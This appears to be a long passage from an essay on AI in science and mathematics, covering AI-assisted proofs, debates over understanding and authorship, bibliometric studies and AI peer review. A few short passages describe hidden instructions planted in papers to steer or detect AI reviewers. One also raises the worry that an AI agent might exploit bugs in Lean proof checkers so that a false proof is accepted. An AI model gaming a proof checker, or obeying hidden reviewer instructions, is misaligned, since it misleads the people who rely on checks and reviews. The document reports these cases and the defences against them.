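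Mathematicians had been making progress on it. In other work released that week, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University showed, with considerable help from AI, that several related equations blow up under a smooth force. *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term* (Tao, 2026) explains that they built on a method by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The method adds small, rapidly varying ripples to a flow, lets the slower motion amplify them until they dominate, and then repeats the process on a finer scale. Tao learned some of the key ideas from Buckmaster by telephone.

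In *After Math*, Silvia De Toffoli and Duede (2026) argue that OpenAI supplied an answer but not yet a solution. Duede is the philosopher who doubted that the old reasons for trusting instruments apply to AlphaFold. They distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check without understanding it, from an intelligible proof, which gives people ideas they can grasp, pass on and use elsewhere. The two used to come together because nobody could produce a huge logical proof without first having the ideas. They add that either can be missing. In 1993, Thurston's critics Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn complained that the proofs accompanying his insights about three-dimensional spaces were too incomplete for others to build on.

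OpenAI had published a paper that people could read, but Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that the Lean proof does not match the paper's argument. They also prove that no algorithm can reliably translate mathematics from ordinary language into a formal one, but this is a worst-case result, so the mismatch in OpenAI's proof is more telling evidence. The Lean code proves the theorem it states, but someone who studies the paper to learn why the theorem is true may be studying a different argument.

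Alpöge and Buckmaster proved the stronger result, blow-up without any outside force, on 20 November. With Matei Coiculescu they did the same for the Euler equations, which leave out internal friction. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked that day's results by how well people had understood them. The Euler proof came first because people could read it. The Navier–Stokes proof still needed to be written up properly, but its strategy was clear. Alpöge and Buckmaster had used a computer to find an approximate flow that repeats itself at ever smaller scales, then proved that an exact one lies nearby. The third result existed only in Lean.

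### Seventeen million lines

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that certain zeros of a function built from the whole numbers all lie on a single line. The positions of these zeros determine how far the number of primes can differ from a smooth estimate. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and the estimate gives about 78,628, an error of 130. If Riemann was right, the error there must be less than 550, and similar limits hold for all larger numbers.

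On the same day as the results on fluids, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. According to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026), his attempt at a version for human readers had passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Mathlib is the shared library of mathematics that Lean users maintain. The volunteers worked through four questions that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had set out for such proofs earlier in the month:

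1. **Is the statement right?** They used the definition of the Riemann hypothesis that was already in Mathlib and that experts had vetted. Alpöge therefore could not have worded it to suit his proof, as KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) points out.
2. **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people built it and got the same output file.
3. **Does the code prove that statement?** Two independent tools compared the theorem in Alpöge's code with the one in Mathlib, and they matched.
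4. **Is the proof valid?** Lean's own core accepted it, and so did several checkers that other people had written in different programming languages.

AI models had got good at finding bugs in Lean's core and in the other checkers, and some people wondered whether an AI agent might exploit one to get a false proof accepted. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reported that he had never seen an agent do so without being asked, but he had written a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem. The volunteers used it on the Riemann proof, so people don't have to take Claude's word for the result in the way that Tymoczko's Martians had to take Simon's.

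The checks did not show why the hypothesis is true. KIberblick reported on 22 November that nobody had yet understood the proof. Tao's first impression was that it uses the full power of modern number theory, and he expected people to need time to digest it, though they could at least ask Alpöge. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) describes how Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. So he knew part of how the proof was found but could not write down all of it for others.

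Several mathematicians were angry that he had published at that stage. Brian Conrad of Stanford University called it "frankly completely outrageous", in a remark Romero quotes from the New York Times. James Maynard, a Fields medallist, thought the proof could rank among the greatest results in mathematics once people understood it.

A second proof appeared the same day, when Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Conrad had been reading the draft for months. Unlike the first proof, it was readable, but it had not been verified to the same standard. According to Torres (2026), *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, readers using AI models reported problems in the draft within about eight hours.

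### A proof that people did read

People can follow some of the proofs that AI produces. In 2009 the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis proposed a conjecture about where quantum computers can be much faster than ordinary ones. It concerns polynomials whose variables are all 1 or −1 and whose values lie between 0 and 1. A variable's influence measures how much the polynomial's value changes, on average, when that variable flips. They conjectured that if such a polynomial varies appreciably and has a low degree, at least one variable must have a large influence, no matter how many variables there are.

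The limit on the values is essential. The sum of n variables, divided by the square root of n, varies a good deal even though each variable has little effect on it. But it doesn't qualify, because its values can be as large as the square root of n.

If a quantum computer reads its input T times, its chance of answering yes is a polynomial of degree at most 2T. An ordinary computer can imitate it on most inputs by repeatedly reading the most influential remaining variable until the polynomial varies too little to matter. If the conjecture is true, this takes few steps, so quantum computers could not answer yes-or-no questions on most inputs with exponentially fewer reads than ordinary computers.

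The Quantum Insider (2026) reported in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* that in early November 2026 a system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence, using an unreleased Anthropic model, proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture on the third day of a run. The proof has a Lean certificate. Aaronson (2026) says in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* that human experts have gone through the proof and understood it, which means people can learn from it as they would from any other proof.

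| Result | Who posed the problem | Who set machines to work on it | Who understood the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-colour theorem, 1976 | Guthrie | Appel and Haken | Specialists knew the strategy, and nobody followed every case |
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force, September 2026 | Clay Mathematics Institute | OpenAI | Unclear, since the paper and the Lean proof differ |
| Navier–Stokes without one, November 2026 | Clay Mathematics Institute | Alpöge and Buckmaster | The strategy was clear, the details less so |
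| Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, November 2026 | Aaronson and Ambainis | Physical Superintelligence | Experts |
| Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 | Riemann | Alpöge | Nobody in full, two days after its release |

People posed every one of these problems, and most had gone unanswered for decades. The first part of the link to human purposes is therefore intact, at least for famous problems. Appel and Haken knew why their 1976 proof worked and used a computer to check the cases. But in November 2026 people did not know why the Riemann proof worked, and the reasons, too, were somewhere in the machine's output.

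Mathematics is the cleanest test of the argument from instruments because a computer can check whether a proof is correct. Biologists who argue over an AI system's finding usually disagree about several things at once, including whether it is right, whether it is new and whether it will ever help a patient. In mathematics, the checker settles whether the result is right and removes most of the worry about epistemic opacity, though mathematicians still disagree about what the proof was for.

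A result without an explanation leaves out more of the value in mathematics than in medicine. A patient benefits from a drug even if nobody knows how it works. Mathematicians, however, had assumed the Riemann hypothesis for decades and proved many theorems that depended on it. Learning that it is true lets them drop that condition, but they had mostly hoped to learn why.

### The medallists' declaration

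On 11 September, three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 Fields medallists, including Tao, Maynard, Pierre Deligne and Peter Scholze, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accept that AI can now solve major open problems in many fields of mathematics, but argue that AI companies harm the subject by using such problems as a benchmark.

On their account, the solution of a famous problem has been a good sign of understanding, because the solver had almost certainly found new ideas, which other mathematicians would then spend years discussing and simplifying until a student could learn them from a textbook. If a machine can produce solutions without that process, a solution is no longer a good sign of understanding, and mass production of true-or-false verdicts "could destroy fertile ground instead of breathing life into new ideas".

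The medallists also worry about people. Supervisors give students problems mainly to develop their skills, and rushed announcements leave no time to credit earlier work. The medallists write that AI-conceived ideas would never fully come alive without mathematicians willing to look after them. This is the third part of the link, dependence on people, from mathematicians' own point of view. The medallists fear that theorems can now exist without the people who used to pass them on to the next generation, and that fewer people will take on that work.

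Thurston's experience with foliations shows that, even without AI, answers can arrive faster than a field can absorb them and drive people away. It also shows that the person responsible can repair some of the damage by explaining more.

### The case against it

More than 7,200 people had signed the declaration by 16 September, but Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist at Cambridge, did not sign it. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) agrees that mathematics faces a crisis and that people learn a great deal from problems they fail to solve. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and began taking differences between successive cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 have differences 7, 19, 37 and 61, which have differences 12, 18 and 24, which in turn differ by 6. He found that repeating this process with nth powers always ends in a constant row, and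 he understood the idea much better when he met it again in class.

But Gowers rejects the claim that solving problems is only a means to understanding. Some mathematicians want above all to solve problems and value understanding because it helps them do so, while others solve problems mainly to gain understanding. He doesn't want to tell the first group, to which he partly belongs, that their temperament is wrong. This is a fair correction, though it may not help the problem-solvers much, since AI does their work most directly.

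Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind applies the argument from instruments to mathematics. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he writes that standards of proof have changed before, from geometry to algebra to computer-assisted proof, and that AI is the next stage. He notes that the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, takes up thousands of pages that no one person can fully absorb, and that mathematicians routinely use theorems they have never digested. He adds that finding longitude was once a celebrated problem, and that nobody misses it now that GPS gives everyone their longitude.

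Nguyen's history is accurate, but the two examples are weak precedents for the Riemann proof. Whoever wrote each part of the classification understood it, though nobody could yet claim that of this proof. Sailors wanted to know their longitude to avoid rocks, so they needed only the answer.

M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich whose reply appears beside Nguyen's, is more persuasive. He agrees that understanding matters most but says that mathematics has never rewarded it. Universities count papers, and journals compete for results. It would be odd, he writes, to spend decades rewarding output and then blame machines for being good at it. Collas likewise thinks the field's economics led people to mistake proofs for its real product long before anyone trained a model. If they are right, the companies exploited an existing gap between what mathematicians value and what they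 reward, and mathematicians could narrow it without the companies' consent.

In *The mathematicians rebel against AI*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2026) finds it disturbing that people may soon carry fewer ideas in their heads because they can get answers from a machine, though he still expects AI to bring enormous benefits to his own subject. He objects most to the medallists' statement that the outcome depends largely on the decisions of the people who control AI, and says they give no argument for it. The objection matters beyond mathematics, since Kulveit and colleagues doubt that deliberate decisions were ever the main thing keeping culture useful to people. If they are right, appealing to those in control may achieve little.

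### Whose name goes on the proof

Mathematicians had begun to write rules before the September results. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), dated 2 June, and thousands of people have signed it. According to the University of Edinburgh, it calls on individuals, organisations and governments to act, and on companies to meet the same standards as academic researchers. Michael Harris of Columbia University, who co-wrote the declaration, argues in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (2026) that company publicity gives a distorted picture of a subject whose main goal is to expand human understanding.

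The Leiden Declaration reserves credit for people. OpenAI instead signs papers as a company, and Anthropic lists Claude as the author, according to *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026). Requiring a human name fits Koskinen's view that somebody has to answer for a result. But Alpöge put his name to the Riemann proof although he could not explain it in full, so a signature no longer shows that the signer understands the work.

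Attribution between people has also become harder, and checking every line of a proof doesn't reveal where the idea came from. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up its approach to Navier–Stokes after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. Buckmaster had also used OpenAI's coding tool in the two months before the announcement, and the company says those prompts could not have influenced its model, according to Live Science. The Copenhagen biologists were in a similar position, having discussed their unpublished enzyme with Claude.

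Most uses of AI in mathematics do not attract this kind of attention. Quanta reported that by late November about half of new mathematics papers disclosed some contribution from AI.

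## AI use, the choice of topics and the judging of papers, 2023 to 2026

Famous proofs and unusual enzymes are a poor guide to ordinary research. To find out whether AI is changing what scientists as a whole study, and who judges their work, researchers have to examine millions of papers. A much-discussed prediction of what they would find appeared before most of that evidence existed.

### Three illusions of understanding

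In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, Messeri and Crockett (2024) reviewed what scientists hoped AI would do for them and sorted these hopes into four roles. An Oracle would digest the literature and suggest hypotheses, a Surrogate would supply data that are hard to collect, a Quant would analyse datasets too large for people, and an Arbiter would judge papers and grant proposals.

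All four roles appeal to scientists because they promise to overcome human limits and biases. Messeri and Crockett think this makes people trust the tools too much, so that they believe they understand more than they do. They name three such illusions:

- In the *illusion of explanatory depth*, a scientist whose model predicts something with 97% accuracy thinks they can explain it.
- In the *illusion of exploratory breadth*, scientists believe they are searching among all testable hypotheses, but are searching only among those that AI tools can test.
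- In the *illusion of objectivity*, they believe that an AI tool has no point of view, or represents every point of view, when it carries those of its developers and training data.

Messeri and Crockett compare the likely result of relying on AI to a field planted with a single crop, which is efficient but vulnerable to pests. They accept that new tools have always drawn scientists toward questions that are easy to study with them. When social scientists moved their studies online, they began asking people about their behaviour more and observing it less, because questionnaires are easier to run on a website. Biologists' preference for convenient genes is a similar case. Messeri and Crockett expect AI to have a stronger effect because it can enter every stage of research and because people treat it as a colleague. They also think that more accurate models won't solve the problem. Their evidence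 comes mostly from psychology, such as experiments in which people who looked things up online overestimated their own knowledge, so it shows that illusions of understanding are plausible but not how common they are among scientists.

### Measuring the breadth of a field

In 2026 *Nature* published a study that seemed to confirm the prediction about breadth. Hao, Xu and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, worked in these steps:

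1. They collected 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They left out computer science and mathematics, where people develop AI methods instead of applying them.
2. They trained a language model called BERT to recognise papers that use AI from their titles and abstracts. It picked out 310,957, or 0.75% of the total.
3. Twelve experts labelled samples by hand to check the model. It earned an F1 score of 0.875, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of flagged papers that really used AI with the share of AI papers that the model caught.
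4. A second program turned each title and abstract into a point in a space of 768 dimensions, placing papers on similar subjects close together.
5. In each field they drew 1,000 AI papers at random, found the average position c of their points, and measured the distance from c to the farthest paper. They called this distance the "knowledge extent". They repeated the draw 1,000 times and did the same for papers without AI.

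The AI papers had a median knowledge extent 4.63% smaller than the others. The gap appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of about two hundred subfields. Extent is a fragile measure because a single outlying paper can determine it. Hao and colleagues also calculated how evenly the papers spread across topics, which no single paper can determine, and the AI papers were more concentrated by that measure too.

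They also counted how often papers that cite the same original work cite each other. If ten papers cite one original, there are 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 possible citations among the ten, so nine actual citations give a score of 20%. The scores were 22% lower for AI papers, so papers citing the same popular AI result tended to build on one another less.

Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior scientists who went on to lead projects did so after an average of 7.3 years if they used AI and 8.7 years if they did not. Teams that used AI had an average of 2.0 junior members, compared with 2.9 on teams that did not. Productive scientists may simply have adopted AI sooner. AI users' advantage persisted when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, but they say they cannot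 fully establish that AI caused it.

### AI, or the data that attract it

Hao and colleagues write that AI adoption "shrinks" the range of topics studied by 4.63%, but they got that figure by comparing AI papers with other papers, not a field before AI with the same field afterwards. When fewer than one paper in a hundred uses AI, those papers can cover a narrow range of topics without the field as a whole becoming narrower.

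It is also unclear whether AI caused the crowding. Hao and colleagues found that the amount of available data explained a good deal of where scientists used AI, while a topic's popularity, earlier impact and funding explained almost nothing. Topics with plenty of data would attract any method that needs data, and the most common AI methods in the study were older ones for finding patterns, such as support vector machines.

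Papers that use AI seem to be more concentrated in a few topics than papers that use other methods, at least so far. *When AI Meets Science* (2026) found that, in most fields, the share of papers in the five most common topics was about 20 percentage points higher among papers that used AI than among the rest. Papers that reported other methods were no more concentrated than papers that reported none. This weakens the objection that papers using any particular method should look narrow because every method suits some topics better than others.

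AlphaFold provides a better test of cause, because it supplied predicted structures for proteins that had none. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that basic research on these proteins then grew by 15 to 40% relative to research on proteins whose structures were already known. Early-stage drug development had not grown in the same way, and experimenters were determining new structures at almost the same rate as before. Together with the study by Hao and colleagues, this suggests that scientists favour subjects that have data, and that AI narrows research when it relies on existing data and can broaden it when it supplies missing data. Hao and colleagues similarly want developers to build AI that helps scientists collect new kinds of data, since major discoveries have usually come from new ways of observing nature.

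To see whether whole fields have narrowed, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, compared the full texts of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. They measured the distance between the vocabularies of pairs of papers, from 0 for identical use of words to 1 for no words in common. The average distance in physics and mathematics hardly changed after language models arrived. Computer science papers grew more alike, but the trend began well before 2022 and has slowed slightly since 2021. Biomedical papers also seemed to converge, but most of the apparent loss of variety came from publishers standardising the format, which Bekkerman and colleagues found by removing 105 stock phrases about matters such as licensing and authors' roles.

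The two studies are compatible. If 1% of the papers in a field used AI and all dealt with the same subject, only one random pair in 10,000 would consist of two such papers, and the field's average would barely move. Bekkerman and colleagues show that no general narrowing had happened by 2025, but they could easily have missed the start of one.

Models by the economist Joshua Gans, summarised in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), suggest that the effect may change as AI improves. In these models, AI of limited power makes it easier to fill gaps between things people already know, so scientists do more incremental work. They turn to more novel questions only when AI becomes powerful enough. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found that papers using AI were already more novel and more cited than others on average, though the results depended on how researchers used it. Nearly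 all these data predate the agents of 2026.

In every study, people still chose the topics, usually for ordinary reasons such as available data and better career prospects. Counts of papers cannot show whether those people were under an illusion about the range of their choices, so researchers would have to ask them what they believed.

### More papers, and less to learn from their prose

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from three archives, dated January 2018 to June 2024. They had a language model rewrite older abstracts and used the differences in vocabulary to estimate which newer abstracts a model had helped to write. They counted an author as having adopted AI from the month of the first flagged abstract. Adopters' output then rose, relative to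 that of similar authors who had not adopted AI, by 36% on arXiv, which covers mainly physics, mathematics and computer science, 53% on the biology archive bioRxiv and 60% on the social science archive SSRN. Authors with Asian names at Asian institutions had the largest increases, up to 89%, probably because writing in English had taken them more time.

Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, showed that the original paper's method would find a rise in output even if AI had no effect. Suppose an author writes at a steady average rate and a detector flags 15% of papers at random. The month before the first flag contains no flagged papers by definition, which is more likely if the author wrote little that month. Output in that month is therefore about 15% below normal on average, and the return to normal looks like a rise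 of about 18%. The three researchers got a similar pattern from random flags, neutral keywords and data that predated ChatGPT.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues replied in August 2026 with *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*. They accept that the distortion is real but calculate that it is too small to explain the whole rise. They compared their detector with one that flagged papers at random at the same rate, and output after their detector's first flag was still 13 to 20% higher than after the first random flag. Another test found a difference of about 7%, but its comparison group included authors who would adopt AI later, which biases the result downwards. The same tests on data from before ChatGPT showed no effect. Some increase therefore seems likely, but it is probably much smaller than first reported, and they do not claim that AI caused it.

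They found that more complex prose went with a better chance of publication in a journal or at a conference for preprints written without AI, but with a worse chance for preprints written with AI. The same reversal appeared in referees' scores for the 7,243 papers submitted to the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. Editors could once treat careful writing as a rough sign of careful work, but AI has made careful-looking writing easy to produce.

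AI users also cited slightly newer and less famous work than before, and more books, which counts against the idea that language models lead everyone to cite the same classics. All these results depend on recognising AI use by its writing style, which changes. For example, Bekkerman and colleagues found that use of the word "delve", once a telltale sign of ChatGPT, peaked in 2024 and fell sharply in 2025.

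### AI reviewers at large conferences

In computer science, conferences publish full papers and have much the same standing as journals in other fields. Submissions to one of the largest, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026. Organisers and referees have both turned to AI to help with the refereeing.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence openly used AI to review papers for its 2026 conference. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that wrote one clearly labelled review for each of 22,977 papers in less than a day, for less than a dollar each. It examined each paper's argument, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance in turn, ran code to test the mathematics, then criticised and revised its own draft. It did not score the papers or replace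 any human referees.

In a survey with 5,834 responses, people rated the AI reviews above human ones on six of nine criteria, including spotting technical errors and raising new points. They also thought the AI reviews focused more on minor issues and made more technical errors. About half of the referees and organisers agreed that the AI had missed something a person would probably have caught. Only 14% reported that it had changed their view of a paper. The survey was voluntary and may have attracted people with strong opinions, but the responses suggest that people used the system as an instrument, reading its output and deciding what to do with it.

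Pangram, a company that sells software for detecting AI text, classified 15,899 of the reviews for ICLR 2026, or 21%, as wholly AI-generated. The software classified no human-written reviews from 2022 that way, so the figure is probably roughly right. ICLR (2025) responded that reviewers are responsible for whatever they post, however they produced it.

Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, compared these reviews with the rest and found that the wholly AI-generated reviews resembled one another slightly more. The difference was larger when they had AI systems review 60 of the papers from scratch. One model used the phrase "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 22% of the papers, while the most common phrases in the conference's own reviews appeared for fewer than 1%. The AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other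 but only 0.15 with people's scores.

Human referees disagree a lot too, so a low correlation with their scores doesn't prove that the AI reviewers were wrong. But agreement among AI reviewers is weak evidence that they are right, because they may all share a defect, as early telescopes did when they showed stars as disks. Baumann and colleagues found one such defect by giving a language model a paper and its AI review and telling it to rewrite the text, without any new research. The rewritten papers scored 0.45 points higher on average with AI reviewers and became more similar to one another. Authors can therefore raise an AI reviewer's score by polishing their writing, even though polish is no longer of much use to human editors in judging a paper.

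ICML's organisers randomly assigned some papers and referees to one of two policies. One banned language models, and the other let referees use them to understand papers and polish reviews, but not to judge papers. In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) report that 27.0% of papers were accepted under the ban and 26.5% under the looser policy, with almost identical average scores. This is good evidence that the choice of policy did not make referees harsher or more lenient, but it could still have changed which papers were accepted.

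The experiment provides less evidence about what happens when AI does the judging, because neither policy allowed that. Referees often broke both policies. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of those under the ban admitted using a language model, and 36.5% of those under the looser policy admitted a use it prohibited. The organisers had hidden instructions in the papers that a language model would follow and a person would not see. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers rejected 497 papers because 398 authors who were also referees had broken the rules. A conference can catch some of the referees who give a paper to a language model, but it can't easily tell whether the others formed their own opinion before asking for help with the wording.

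### Agents4Science

James Zou of Stanford University and four colleagues organised Agents4Science, an online conference on 22 October 2025 that let AI systems both write and referee the papers. Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*, report that the conference received 315 submissions, of which 253 were complete. Every paper had to have an AI system as its main author, and human co-authors had to state how much of each stage the AI had done.

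Three language models scored each complete paper from 1 to 6. The 79 papers that averaged at least 4 went on to a human expert, who did not see the AI reviews. The organisers considered both kinds of review and accepted 48 papers.

| AI reviewer | Average score for all papers | Average gap from the human expert's score, on the 79 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0 | 1.09 |
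| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.23 | 2.73 |

Gemini's review described one paper as "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless", while the human expert suspected that it reported only favourable results. The AI reviewers did catch real mistakes, including a number in the text that contradicted a table. The organisers' automatic check of references found at least one doubtful entry in more than half of the papers. The organisers also found two papers with hidden instructions meant to influence the AI reviewers, and accepted neither.

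People did more of the work in accepted papers than in submissions overall. The AI did at least 95% of every stage in 23% of submissions but in only 15% of accepted papers. Human authors were most involved in forming hypotheses and designing experiments, and left more of the analysis and writing to the AI. Several complained that the AI lacked creativity. The authors estimated these figures themselves, and the rules excluded papers that relied heavily on laboratory work by people, so the conference provides little evidence about most experimental science.

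Agents4Science nevertheless used AI to judge papers, which has no precedent among earlier instruments. Telescopes and the trigger at CMS don't assess whether a physicist's argument is sound or important. The organisers used scores from three language models to eliminate 174 papers before any human expert had assessed them. They sent none of the 174 to the experts as a check, so nobody knows whether some were good. Tests of how well models choose between research proposals give some reason to doubt the models' judgement.

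The precedent is small, since the conference was set up to try the idea, and people still made the decisions at the three large conferences. All four also deal mainly with AI research, whose referees are unusually familiar with the tools, so they may not predict what medical journals or funding agencies will do. But because fields have needed human referees, ordinary scientists have had some power over what their field accepts. The 2026 meeting that tried AI reviews needed more than 28,000 committee members, nearly three times as many as the year before, and any of them could have refused. Such refusals matter less when an AI review costs less than a dollar. In a survey that Baumann and colleagues cite, 56% of ICLR's 2025 reviewers did not want conferences to issue official AI reviews.

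## The dispute over whether past instruments are a fair comparison

People who are sceptical of worries about automated science can point out that organisers choose to use an AI reviewer, however cheap it is, and can drop it next year. Critics reply that earlier machines never made the people in a field dispensable, so their history can't show what would happen if a machine did. The two sides agree on most of the history but disagree about what follows from it.

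### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) give the most developed version of the sceptical view in *AI as Normal Technology*. They count even powerful general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the internet as normal, and argue that people should treat AI like these technologies, not as a separate species.

Their later guide to the essay, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, describes a long chain of events between an improvement in AI and any effect on society. Companies have to build products, users have to learn them, and organisations and laws often have to change. People can influence what happens at every stage. Many limits on AI's power also lie outside the AI system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. The argument fits medicine well, because a hypothesis about leukaemia can't help patients until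 a laboratory tests it, a company pays for trials and a regulator approves the drug.

The essay also argues that biology does not fix what people can do. Someone brought to the present from the prehistoric savanna could not forecast an election, while a trained team with good polls can. If human ability comes mostly from mastering tools, better AI also makes people more able. In Wladawsky-Berger's (2025) summary, the essay therefore predicts that people and organisations will stay in control, and that a growing share of each job will be working with and controlling AI.

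*Could AI slow science?* (2025), by the same two writers, argues that AI may benefit individual scientists without benefiting science, and calls AI's effect so far "an unhealthy shock to science". A sceptic can therefore accept the evidence that the number of papers is growing and still hold that AI is a tool that people are using badly.

The view is hard to test, however. Narayanan and Kapoor write in the guide that a breakthrough announced tomorrow should not make anyone doubt it, because their claim is about how slowly effects spread, not about what AI can do. On those terms, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't count against them. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply, suggests that the essay is popular because people would like it to be true, which may be so but doesn't affect whether they are right.

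### Discoveries that people shared with computers

Computers have surprised their users since 1953, although critics often treat AI as new because it produces ideas that its users did not have. That year, Enrico Fermi, John Pasta, Stanislaw Ulam and Mary Tsingou used a computer at Los Alamos to simulate a chain of weights joined by springs whose pull was not quite proportional to their stretch. The four expected the energy to spread evenly along the chain, but it spread out, came back, and spread out again. Georgescu dates the start of computational physics to this result, which later helped lead to chaos theory and to the discovery of solitons, waves that travel without changing shape. In the 1960s the mathematicians Bryan Birch and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer arrived at their conjecture about elliptic curves, now a Millennium Prize Problem, from calculations on a Cambridge computer.

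A more recent example is Melvin, a program by the physicist Mario Krenn that designs quantum experiments. It found an asymmetrical arrangement for producing a symmetrical quantum state. Krenn's supervisor, Anton Zeilinger, thought some human bias had kept the physicists from finding it, according to Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts to Ask the Questions* (2025). The experiment took four more years to carry out, and it worked. Robert Fickler, who helped build it, nevertheless thought Melvin had contributed speed more than insight.

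Krenn has since tried to make such designs easier to learn from. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, write that people usually need weeks to see why a computer's design works. A later program, Theseus, draws each design as a simplified graph, and in one case the physicists recognised the principle at once and extended it to a more general problem. People set the goal and improved the program so that they could understand its designs, while the program did the searching. This is a good example of what sceptics mean when they say that people and tools have always shared discovery.

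Many who expect a great deal from AI agree that people will still choose the questions. Jimenez and colleagues use the biologist Stuart Kauffman's phrase "the adjacent possible" for ideas within one step of what people already know. They think AI is superb at exploring these ideas, and that people's task is to decide which ones matter and open up new areas.

This division of labour may not last, though. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* warns of "hypernormal science", in which predictions keep improving while scientists become less able to ask new kinds of question. A program trained on electromagnetic measurements might have predicted them perfectly without leading anyone to radio, which came from James Clerk Maxwell's theory. Jimenez and colleagues fear that people who leave the difficult work to a machine will lose the abilities that produce original ideas. People would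 then still choose the questions, but with less of the experience that teaches them which questions are good.

### A history with people always in it

The critics' main reply comes from Kulveit and colleagues, who stress that people remained necessary through every earlier change in technology. Calculators took over arithmetic, for example, but people still had to decide when arithmetic would help, whereas AI can increasingly do both.

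In *The Agentification of Scientific Research*, the Stanford physicist Qi (2026) writes that earlier information technology stored, moved and retrieved information but left interpretation and judgment to people. Qi proposes treating AI as a collaborator rather than a tool once it contributes as much to a project as a graduate student would. Some AI agents of 2026 arguably meet that standard. But a graduate student who finds a project pointless can complain or leave, and replacing the student with an AI system removes that check, even if the system does the work better.

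Jimenez and colleagues want institutions to govern AI as an "epistemic actor", a participant in making and testing knowledge, rather than as a mere instrument. They say that current systems do not yet fit that description. Their own multi-agent program, Denario, worked out which hidden symmetries keep certain alternative theories of gravity free of physically impossible "ghosts", but people had told it to look for them. The label matters mostly because of the rules that would follow from it, such as their suggestion that a person should give explicit, recorded permission before an AI system starts any physical experiment.

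In *The Death Of The Scientist*, the astrobiologist Sara Imari Walker sees science as a society's way of agreeing on how to describe the world. Machines could plainly automate it if it were only a method of observing, guessing, testing and analysing. But in her view an idea in one person's mind isn't yet scientific knowledge, so people have to put their ideas into shared symbols and argue over which descriptions to adopt. Astronomers could have kept adding circles to Ptolemy's model of the planets to improve its predictions, much as engineers add nodes to a neural network. They moved to Newton's because it explained more, uniting falling objects on Earth with the motions of the planets.

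Both sides can cite Walker's essay. Walker lists AI with telescopes, microscopes and radiometric dating as tools through which a society perceives the world, and concludes that AI will certainly not replace scientists, because it works within descriptions that people give it. But Walker also warns that science could die if people mistake the automated method for the whole of it. The conclusion that AI won't replace scientists rests partly on a definition, which weakens it. If science is by nature a negotiation among people, then a fully automated research system can't be doing science, but funders might still pay for its results, and the definition doesn't settle whether people would have any influence over the system.

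### The odds argument

Probability helps to show how much the history can settle. Consider two hypotheses:

- **Firm link:** science stays tied to human purposes whatever machines do.
- **Conditional link:** science stays tied to human purposes only while research needs people.

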